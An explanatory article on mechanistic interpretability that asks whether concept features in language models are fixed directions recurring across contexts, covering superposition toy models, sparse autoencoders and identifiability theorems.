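# Whether single-concept features in language models are the directions that recur across contexts

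## What it means for a feature to recur across contexts

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assumes that a model has one fixed direction in the space of its internal numbers for each concept, such as the Arabic language or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that this direction returns whenever the concept is present. A property that the model represents in this way is called a feature. If the assumption is right, researchers can compile a list of directions once and use it to read the model's internal state on any text. Otherwise, a label that fits a direction in a hundred example texts may not fit it in the next one.

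### Activation vectors, directions and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then revise one after another. The list that the model holds at one layer for one token is an activation vector. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, a layer adds its output to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the resulting sum:

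activation after layer ℓ = starting vector for the token + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction here is a vector of length one. An activation's strength along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the activation (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), this is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The dot product of two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite.

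The easiest directions to inspect are the network's own coordinates. Some parts of a transformer apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates a special role, and researchers call them neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so in theory one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the weights to match and get a model that behaves identically. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined evidence that some of its coordinates stand out in practice, and tentatively attributed this to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

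Even where neurons have a special role, they make poor units of meaning because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are polysemantic. A unit that responds to only one concept is monosemantic.

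The usual explanation for why neurons mix concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in small artificial networks. But Bricken and colleagues argue that neurons would mix concepts even without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and each of four kinds of input, A to D, calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but is left with three equally likely tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model is always left with two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7.

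### The linear representation hypothesis

If single neurons don't represent single concepts, combinations of neurons might. The idea goes back to word embeddings, an earlier technique that assigns each word one vector. Researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if the same step led from male to female for every pair of words. How well this method works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on analogies of this kind but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

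For language models the same idea takes the form of an equation. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, with x for an activation vector:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength on the input, and b is a constant offset. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, but given the strengths, the activation is just a weighted sum of the directions plus the offset.

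In this equation the strengths vary with the input and the directions do not. Fitting the equation to a model's activations therefore gives fixed directions whatever the model does, just as fitting a straight line to data always gives a straight line. Because the equation assumes that the directions are fixed, the evidence for this has to come from how well the sum reproduces the activations and how the directions behave on new text. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state the equation as a postulate, derive predictions from it and test them.

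A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They rejected "whatever humans find understandable" because a network might discover something useful that people do not yet understand. They also rejected calling any function of the input a feature, because this leaves out what seemed special about their examples, including that "the same features" form reliably across models. So recurrence was part of the idea of a feature from early on. It is also part of the idea of a concept, which Barez and colleagues define as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts. It does not follow from this definition that the model's direction for a concept is equally reusable.

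### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can read the directions off a model's weights. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few ingredients out of a large stock. It has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each ingredient is present:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the ingredients:

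x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

This is the right-hand side of the equation for the linear representation hypothesis, now with directions that the SAE has learned. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over very many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most strengths are exactly zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. A common alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k highest strengths on each token. An SAE's L0 is the average number of non-zero strengths per token.

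Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and most closely studied one with 4,096 learned units. Each unit is called a latent, and the vector it contributes to the SAE's output is its decoder direction. Together, these directions form the SAE's dictionary. A latent is active, or fires, on a token when its strength there is above zero.

Latents and features differ, though much of the literature calls both "features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use separate notation for the two. They assume that the model has some unknown true features and hope that each has a close counterpart in the dictionary. The loss does not guarantee this, because it rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and has no term for meaning or for whether a second SAE would find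 the same latents. One of their latents fires almost only on apostrophes, but other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Either the model distinguishes kinds of apostrophe or the SAE has split one feature across several latents, and we cannot tell which from a list of the tokens on which the latent fires.

### Three kinds of recurrence

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. The claim that clean features recur across contexts has a similar looseness. It can mean any of these:

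1. A latent fires whenever its concept is present.
2. Independently trained dictionaries contain the same direction.
3. A direction keeps its meaning, and its effect on the model's output, from one context to another.

The first claim is about sensitivity, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines as the likelihood that a detector fires given that the concept is present. Specificity is the likelihood that the concept is present given that the detector fires. It is easier to check because a researcher need only read the texts on which a latent fired, while checking sensitivity requires finding the texts on which it should have fired. To test the second claim, researchers compare decoder directions across dictionaries and usually count a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. The third claim combines two tests that Bricken and colleagues set for a useful decomposition. A description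 of when the feature is active must make sense on diverse data, and the feature's downstream effects must be consistent with that description.

A latent can fire reliably and keep its meaning across contexts, yet be missing from a second SAE trained on the same model. Suppose two researchers each train an SAE on one model, from different random starting values. The first SAE has a latent that fires on every mention of rain and on nothing else, and strengthening it always makes words about rain more likely. The second SAE covers the same texts with one latent for drizzle and another for downpours, and neither points close to the direction of the rain latent.

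Suppose instead that both dictionaries contain the rain direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and that both also have a monsoon latent, which is the only one of the two that fires on sentences about monsoons. The rain direction is now reproducible and means rain wherever it is active, but it is inactive on some text about rain. Or suppose that both dictionaries share a direction that is active at every mention of rain and also on lines about grief in song lyrics, where strengthening it makes the model produce words of mourning. A researcher who had tested this direction only on weather reports would have been fairly confident that it was a rain feature.

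### The strong and the weak hypothesis

How much recurrence to expect depends on how literally one equates features with directions. Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak reading, in which networks represent some features as directions, from a strong reading, in which they represent all features that way. Smith adds that much work with SAEs also assumes each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation. Together, the strong reading and this assumption imply that a model consists of a definite list of features, so a long enough list would describe it completely.

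Few researchers have defended that position explicitly. Elhage and colleagues came close with their definition of a feature, and they expected decomposition into directions to be widespread in networks. Chris Olah, one of those colleagues, went further in Anthropic's 2024 updates. Olah observed that an SAE with 13 million features had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred of these. Olah inferred that at least two orders of magnitude more features were still missing. As Smith replied, this follows only if a model must give a fact a direction in order to store it.

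Smith's main objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can obey the rule for moving knights without containing that rule as a separate item, because the rule may exist only in the combined effect of many small computations. A program can also contain items that correspond to nothing in the outside world, such as a loop counter, which has a clear function but no meaning apart from the loop. These arguments show that language models could work this way, but not how often they do. Smith's one observation from real models bears directly on the third kind of recurrence. In small Pythia models, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical task, but looked more specialised in the texts from the whole dataset that activated them most. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title and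 that the field had largely moved away from the strong view.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports direct counterexamples, such as models representing the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Olah responded by loosening the definition of a feature to allow several dimensions, as long as features add together and scale in strength. This preserves much of the mathematics but gives up the idea that each concept corresponds to a single direction.

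The strong view has the merit of being testable. Smith noted that if a definite list of features exists, a wide enough and well-tuned SAE ought to converge on it, and in 2024 Smith knew of no evidence that this happened even in toy models. Peng and colleagues, the most recent defenders of a definite list, accept that SAEs which differ only in their random starting values learn different features. They answer that a dictionary smaller than the list can recover only part of it, starting with the most common features, so dictionaries may differ and still share a core set of features.

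The weak view is much safer, and it is hard to see what would refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that every new concept and every new model needs a new test, and that the result can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to detect "black" and "white" pieces from its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate. When researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" instead, accuracy at one layer reached 99%. The first result could have been mistaken for evidence against linear representation, when the researchers had only guessed wrong about which concept the network used.

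For many purposes the weak view is enough. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recommend SAEs for finding concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance, such as what makes readers click on a headline. A latent can suggest a good hypothesis about headlines even if it misses half the relevant ones and no other dictionary contains it, because the researcher can then test the hypothesis without the SAE. Someone using a latent to detect deception has no later test to catch what it misses, so the latent needs to fire every time deception occurs.

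## How superposition hides directions that never change

Even if a model gives every feature one fixed direction, those directions can be hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows why, using networks small enough that Elhage and colleagues could read every feature's direction from the weights.

### The toy model

The input to the network is a list x of n numbers, and each number is the strength of one invented feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

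h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W gives the direction of feature i in the compressed space, so h is a weighted sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that stands for how much the feature would help a real network at its task:

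loss = average of I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + …

Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature 1 is

(W₁·W₁)x₁ + (W₁·W₂)x₂ + (W₁·W₃)x₃ + …

Only the first term comes from feature 1. The rest is interference, the false signal that other active features produce when their directions are not at right angles to W₁.

Without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of storing extra features, so the best network with m dimensions stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows how the ReLU changes this with an example in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network can point them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then means feature 1 is active, and a negative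 h means feature 2 is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing only feature 1 and always outputting 0 for feature 2 gives an error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Low accuracy from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent a feature.

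### What happens as features become rarer

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, less important ones began to share dimensions in opposite pairs. On the sparsest data, even the most important features shared dimensions with others.

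To study the switch in isolation, Elhage and colleagues went back to two features and one dimension and varied both the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The network either ignored this feature, gave it the whole dimension or superposed it on the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. They call this a phase change. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath used an exact calculation to find another outcome for a version of the network without a bias. When both features are important and frequent, they can end up pointing the same way, and the network can no longer tell them apart.

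With thousands of features, the change is more gradual. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with long vectors and a group with vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the networks became wider, the number of represented features rose continuously to 10,000 and exceeded the number of dimensions at every width.

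The width a network needs to give every feature a direction grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. So the required width depends mostly on E and only weakly on n. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get more room and the rare ones are the last to be represented. In a network that is too narrow, a rare feature may have no direction at all, so no direction for it can recur across contexts.

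The represented features often form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / [(Ŵᵢ·W₁)² + (Ŵᵢ·W₂)² + …]

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved that features must form regular arrangements like these once they use all the available capacity. This geometry may not extend far beyond the toy model. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought some of it seemed "too elegant to be true". In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained similar networks on features that were active only 0.1% of the time and found no clean geometry.

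### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Take five directions of length one in a plane, numbered in order and 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two directions further apart is cos 144° = −0.809. If active features have strength 1, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
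|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 is active alone, both its neighbours get a false reading of 0.309. When features 1 and 2 are active together, their readings are somewhat too high, but the answer is essentially right.

When features 1 and 3 are active, the readout is badly wrong. Their sum points along direction 2, so the readout gives 0.618 for feature 2, which is inactive, and only 0.191 for each active feature. A better readout would not help, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 would produce the same activation vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. If red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then a dark red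 and a medium salmon have the same vector.

The ReLU removes all the negative readings, so much of the interference has no effect. A negative bias can remove small positive readings too. With a bias of −0.309, feature 1 alone gives 0.691 for itself and zero for everything else. Making the vectors about 20% longer and the bias −0.447 restores the 0.691 to 1, but it weakens the readings of weak features: a true strength of 0.5 reads 0.28, and anything below 0.309 reads zero. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained ended up with a compromise, a slight negative bias. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the bias makes matters worse, because it removes every reading except the false one for feature 2.

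Sparsity has the largest effect because it makes it rare for several features to be active at once. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active 1% of the time, the share is 98%.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, so each overlap between feature directions can be much smaller, but there are many more overlaps. Well-spread directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have dot products of around 0.016. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, with suitable directions and bias, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) can identify exactly which features are active when each feature is either 0 or 1. For n features in d dimensions, this works with high probability when up to about d/log n features are active at random. It is guaranteed for every combination only up to about √d active features. With 4,096 dimensions and a million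 features, these limits are roughly 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors. Deliberate attacks could exploit the gap between them. Elhage and colleagues designed small input changes to maximize interference and found that networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them as superposition formed.

In all these cases, each feature's direction stays the same. Whenever feature 2 is active, it contributes the same vector, scaled by its strength. But the first coordinate of the plane responds to all five features, and the reading along direction 2 is sometimes high when feature 2 is absent. A neuron that responds to unrelated concepts, or a direction that sometimes gives a false positive, is therefore not good evidence against fixed directions.

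The toy model isn't evidence for fixed directions either, because Elhage and colleagues defined its compression as h = Wx, which allows no other kind. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues more specifically that the toy model is penalized for any positive interference that gets past its bias, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts.

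*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) comes closest to a test on real language models. It treats every token as a feature and uses a toy model to predict that a language model's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width (an exponent of 1). The exponent fitted to open models was 0.91, which is fairly close. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis looked for superposition only in the final step, which turns activations into token predictions. It did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers look for most concepts.

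### Superposition is not the same as polysemanticity

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The observation is not in doubt. According to the same essay, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and only 5,203 of those explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

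Superposition can produce neurons that respond to more than one feature. In another version of the toy model, with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the compressed layer, which turns its coordinates into neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron responded to only one feature. At 15%, two of the five neurons still did, and at 8% none did.

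A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues' example with four kinds of input showed. A rotation is enough. Suppose that two features lie along two neurons, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Rotating back would restore one neuron per feature, so a method that only looks for the right rotation will solve this case. It will fail when five features share two dimensions, because no rotation can give each of them its own neuron.

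Chance can also put several features on one neuron. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which random starting weights did this and training left the features there, even though the networks had room for every feature. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the researcher has the wrong features in mind. The essay describes how a network can multiply two numbers, x and y, using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Someone who varied x and y separately would call these neurons polysemantic, although the network has only two quantities to represent and room for both.

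According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model. They guess that superposition accounts for a substantial share, which seems reasonable given how many things a language model has to keep track of. Still, we can't tell from a count of polysemantic neurons how many features a model has or whether their directions overlap.

### When features occur together

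Most of these experiments assumed that features occur independently, but in language they don't. For example, a text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December.

Elhage and colleagues tested a few simple correlations between features. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. When features always occur together, the networks tended to represent them at right angles, where they cannot interfere. When there was no room for this, the features ended up side by side, and with even less room, they merged into one direction for their sum. Merging matters most for recurrence because it leaves neither feature with its own direction. The shared direction would recur reliably on new text, but it would not represent a single concept.

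In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages. They trained the toy model to compress and rebuild these lists. Each word is a feature, so the correct features are known, but they now occur together as words do in real text.

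In this setting, interference is sometimes helpful. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. The months form a circle, with January close to December and February because it appears with them more often than with August.

The clearest case is "Beatles". When the network received only this word or only a band member's surname, it recovered almost none of the variance. In real passages it recovered more than half, because related words supplied the missing signal. The reading was better in context than in isolation for 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppress most of the false signal.

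The direction for "Beatles" is constant, but the activation along it depends heavily on the surrounding words. A researcher who tested the network on single words would conclude that it barely represents the band. A feature can therefore fail to fire when its concept is present, even though its direction never changes.

Helpful interference was most common in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training. This is because vectors that share a few patterns can be much shorter in total than vectors that each represent a separate word. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

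Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference from structural interference. Interference is incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions only because they rarely appear together. It is structural when features overlap because they are related, as the days of the week are. Removing incidental interference recovers the features, but removing structural interference discards what the model has learned about how they relate.

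Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that lists of words are much less rich than a language model. But their toy model reproduces clusters of related features and circles of months, which researchers have also found in real models. The version with independent features explains neither. This makes their toy model a more believable picture of real superposition, though other processes could produce the same shapes.

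### Interference weights

Interference affects both the readings of features and the connections between them. Those connections matter for understanding how a model computes its answers. Researchers can estimate how strongly a feature in one layer drives a feature in a later one by multiplying the weights along the path between them. Superposition adds connections that serve no purpose, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights.

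The toy model already contains connections that exist only because its features have to share space, and that do nothing to reduce the loss. Its matrix WᵀW gives the connection from every input feature to every output feature. Since the task is only to copy the input, the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The pentagon's matrix also has ones on the diagonal, but every other entry is either 0.309 or −0.809. These extra connections affect what the network computes. For example, when feature 1 is active, it pushes up the output for feature 2.

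Olah and colleagues trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, that differed only in their random seed, and compared their connections. The useful connections were large and positive in both models, but the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the useful connections agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. Olah and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the connections from features to predicted tokens in the small language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

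This suggests using recurrence as a filter, by training twice and keeping only what appears both times. That would be valuable if it worked, because the alternatives are poor. Removing each connection in turn and measuring the change in loss is principled but takes far too much computation, since ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Discarding small connections takes little computation, but in a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many useful connections were no larger than the interference.

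Interference can also recur, which weakens the filter. Olah and colleagues had to choose the settings of the harder model carefully, partly because in other settings both runs could arrive at the same arrangement of features, with the same interference. Correlations in the data should make this more likely. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that comparing models could reveal polysemantic neurons if features were grouped at random, but that correlations strongly influence the grouping. For example, training two networks on the same text encourages both to let "December" make "Christmas" more likely. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence that a connection is not an accident of the random seed, but the connection may still be a by-product of which words tend to appear together. Olah and colleagues presented their work as preliminary and asked readers to hold its claims with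 low confidence.

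## How a sparse autoencoder looks for recurring directions, and when it finds them

The loss of a sparse autoencoder measures only how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs the data. If the finished dictionary contains the model's own directions, this is because reconstructing the data with them gave the lowest loss.

### Why reuse lowers the loss

An SAE limits both the number of latents in its dictionary and how many can be active at once. If any number could be active, an SAE with 2d latents could rebuild every d-dimensional activation vector perfectly from the coordinate axes and their opposites. Countless other sets of directions would work just as well, so nothing would favour the model's features. If the dictionary could be any size, an SAE could keep a separate latent for every activation vector in its training data. Each token would then need only one active latent, but the latents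 would be useless on new text.

With both limits in place, shared directions have an advantage. Suppose a model represents objects in 10 colours and 10 shapes, with one direction for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with one latent per combination needs 100 latents, with one active at a time. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape needs only 20, with two active at a time, and can also represent a purple cone even if none appeared in training. With only 20 latents, the first dictionary would cover a fifth of the combinations, while the second would cover them all.

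This advantage disappears when the sparsity limit is too tight, because a tight limit favours directions that bundle several features together. If only one latent can be active and the dictionary has room for 100, separate latents for the combinations give the lower loss. A small dictionary has the opposite effect and favours directions that many inputs share.

The loss also favours common features. If a feature has strength s and is active on a share p of tokens, a latent for it lowers the average squared error by about p × s², as long as its direction barely overlaps with the others. A latent for a feature on 1% of tokens therefore lowers the error 100 times as much as a latent for an equally strong feature on 0.01% of them.

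Peng and colleagues compare an SAE's dictionary to the vocabulary of someone who can learn only a few words. Suppose this person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would describe the scene and save a word. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. This vocabulary is as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but it needs two words for a lone tree. No combination of its words describes a lone sidewalk, because an SAE's strengths can't be negative.

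The strength of this pressure depends on how often trees and sidewalks appear apart. If most trees stand beside sidewalks and no sidewalk ever appears without a tree, the invented words give shorter descriptions on average than "tree" and "sidewalk" do. An SAE can then learn a direction that the model doesn't use, because two features usually occur together.

### How the sparsity rules differ

The L1 penalty, the second term in the original SAE loss, encourages such mergers because it adds up the strengths of all active latents. If two features at right angles are both active with strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, about 1.41, so merging cuts the penalty by almost 30%. The penalty also lowers the strength of every active latent. For a latent on its own, with strength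 f and a feature of true strength s, the value of f that minimises (s − f)² + λf is s − λ/2, so the latent stays at zero when s is below λ/2.

TopK avoids this weakening because it limits the number of active latents and not their strengths. But it sets the same limit for every token, although some tokens presumably carry more features than others. When a token has more features than the limit allows, the SAE has to leave some out or cover several with one latent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary by token. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of k per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero.

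Matryoshka SAEs replace the reconstruction term of the loss with a sum over nested parts of the dictionary (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*). These might be the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on up to the full set, and each part has to rebuild the activations without the latents that follow. The first part does this best if it contains common, general features, so replacing a latent for music with many latents for separate genres raises the loss.

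### When only one dictionary fits

Peng and colleagues' postulate is a stricter version of the equation for the linear representation hypothesis. With M directions and no offset, every activation vector x is exactly

x = Az

Here the columns of A are the directions, and z is the list of their strengths, of which none are negative and at most K are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some constant γ > 0,

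‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number is 2K because the difference between two lists with K active features each can have that many non-zero entries. The condition ensures that A never turns such a difference into zero, so two different lists of features always produce different activation vectors. The five directions in a plane fail this test if two features can be active at once, because features 1 and 3 together produced the same vector as a weaker feature 2 alone.

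The uniqueness theorem also requires that, for every set of K features, there are inputs on which only those features are active, and that their strengths vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. For example, if trees and sidewalks always appeared together and at equal strength, the inputs with only those two features active would all lie on one line, and a single direction would describe them perfectly.

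When these conditions hold, no dictionary can reproduce every activation with fewer than K active latents. Any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces them all must be the model's own, apart from the order of its latents. A smaller dictionary that reproduces them all must use at least 2K active latents on some input. For example, if inputs have up to 8 active features (K = 8), a dictionary with even one direction left out needs at least 16 active latents on some input.

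This is a strong conclusion, and Peng and colleagues point out that one could take it as evidence against the hypothesis. The theorem shows that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions in the sense of the postulate, a researcher has almost no freedom in choosing the directions. It does not show that a definite list of features exists, and it covers only dictionaries that reproduce every activation exactly, which no real SAE does.

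### Why common features come first

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small and only roughly accurate. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. Suppose that an SAE with m latents has the right sparsity, K, and a loss within a fixed factor of the best possible. The theorem guarantees that it recovers every feature for which

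pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on m or M. A feature is recovered if at least one latent has a direction close to the feature's and at least one latent, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature. An SAE therefore finds a feature if the feature is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for.

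The guarantee is easy to work out when frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, so that pᵢ = c/i². The tail is then

T(m) = c/(m + 1)² + c/(m + 2)² + … ≈ c/m

and the condition becomes c/i² ≥ C × c/m, or i ≤ √(m/C). The number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. If C were 1, a dictionary with 4,096 latents would be sure to contain the 64 most common features, and one with 65,536 latents would be sure to contain 256. The guaranteed share falls from 1.6% to 0.4%. For a general exponent α above 1, the number grows as m^(1 − 1/α), and for α of 1 or less the power law gives no guarantee.

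Peng and colleagues describe the bound as weak, and in their simulations the SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. They simulated 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly 8 active on each input, and trained TopK SAEs of six sizes. With an exponent of 1.6 and the correct k, around 95% of the latents in a smaller SAE had a counterpart with nearly the same firing pattern in every larger one. When k was far too low, the match in firing patterns suffered most. The same directions can therefore recur in several dictionaries even though the corresponding latents fire on different inputs.

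### Conditions that real text may not meet

The recovery principle assumes that exactly K features are active on every input, although a token in a legal contract may well have more active features than a comma in a shopping list. It also assumes that the SAE's sparsity matches K, but nobody knows K for a real model. The uniqueness theorem requires that, for every set of K features, some input activates exactly that set. With 1,000 features taken 10 at a time, there are more than 10²³ such sets, and many would make no sense as text. Both theorems also assume that feature directions are fixed.

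The condition most clearly at odds with language is that every feature must sometimes be active without any given other feature. A text about jazz is always a text about music. Peng and colleagues deal with this in a third theorem, for families of one parent feature and two children that never occur without it. A large enough SAE still recovers when each member of a common family is active, but not necessarily its direction. To see why, write a for the direction of music, b for the direction of jazz, and s and t for their strengths. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

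sa + tb = (s + λt)a + t(b − λa)

The right-hand side uses the same number of latents, and they fire on the same texts, but the jazz latent now points along b − λa instead of b. If a and b are at right angles and λ = 1, the cosine similarity between the two jazz directions is 0.71, barely above the usual threshold for a match. With a slightly larger λ, the two dictionaries' jazz latents would not count as a match, even though they fire on exactly the same texts.

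Other identifiability results need similar conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE with enough latents can recover the true features completely as sparsity approaches its extreme, where an input almost never has more than one active feature. The proof also requires the dot products between different feature directions to be zero or negative. Extreme sparsity is an easy case because a feature that is active alone has no interference from others, and it is far from what happens in a language model. The main theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more than one active feature per input, up to a limit, and doesn't require knowing the total number of features. However, it identifies only the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, and it requires at least as many data points as features.

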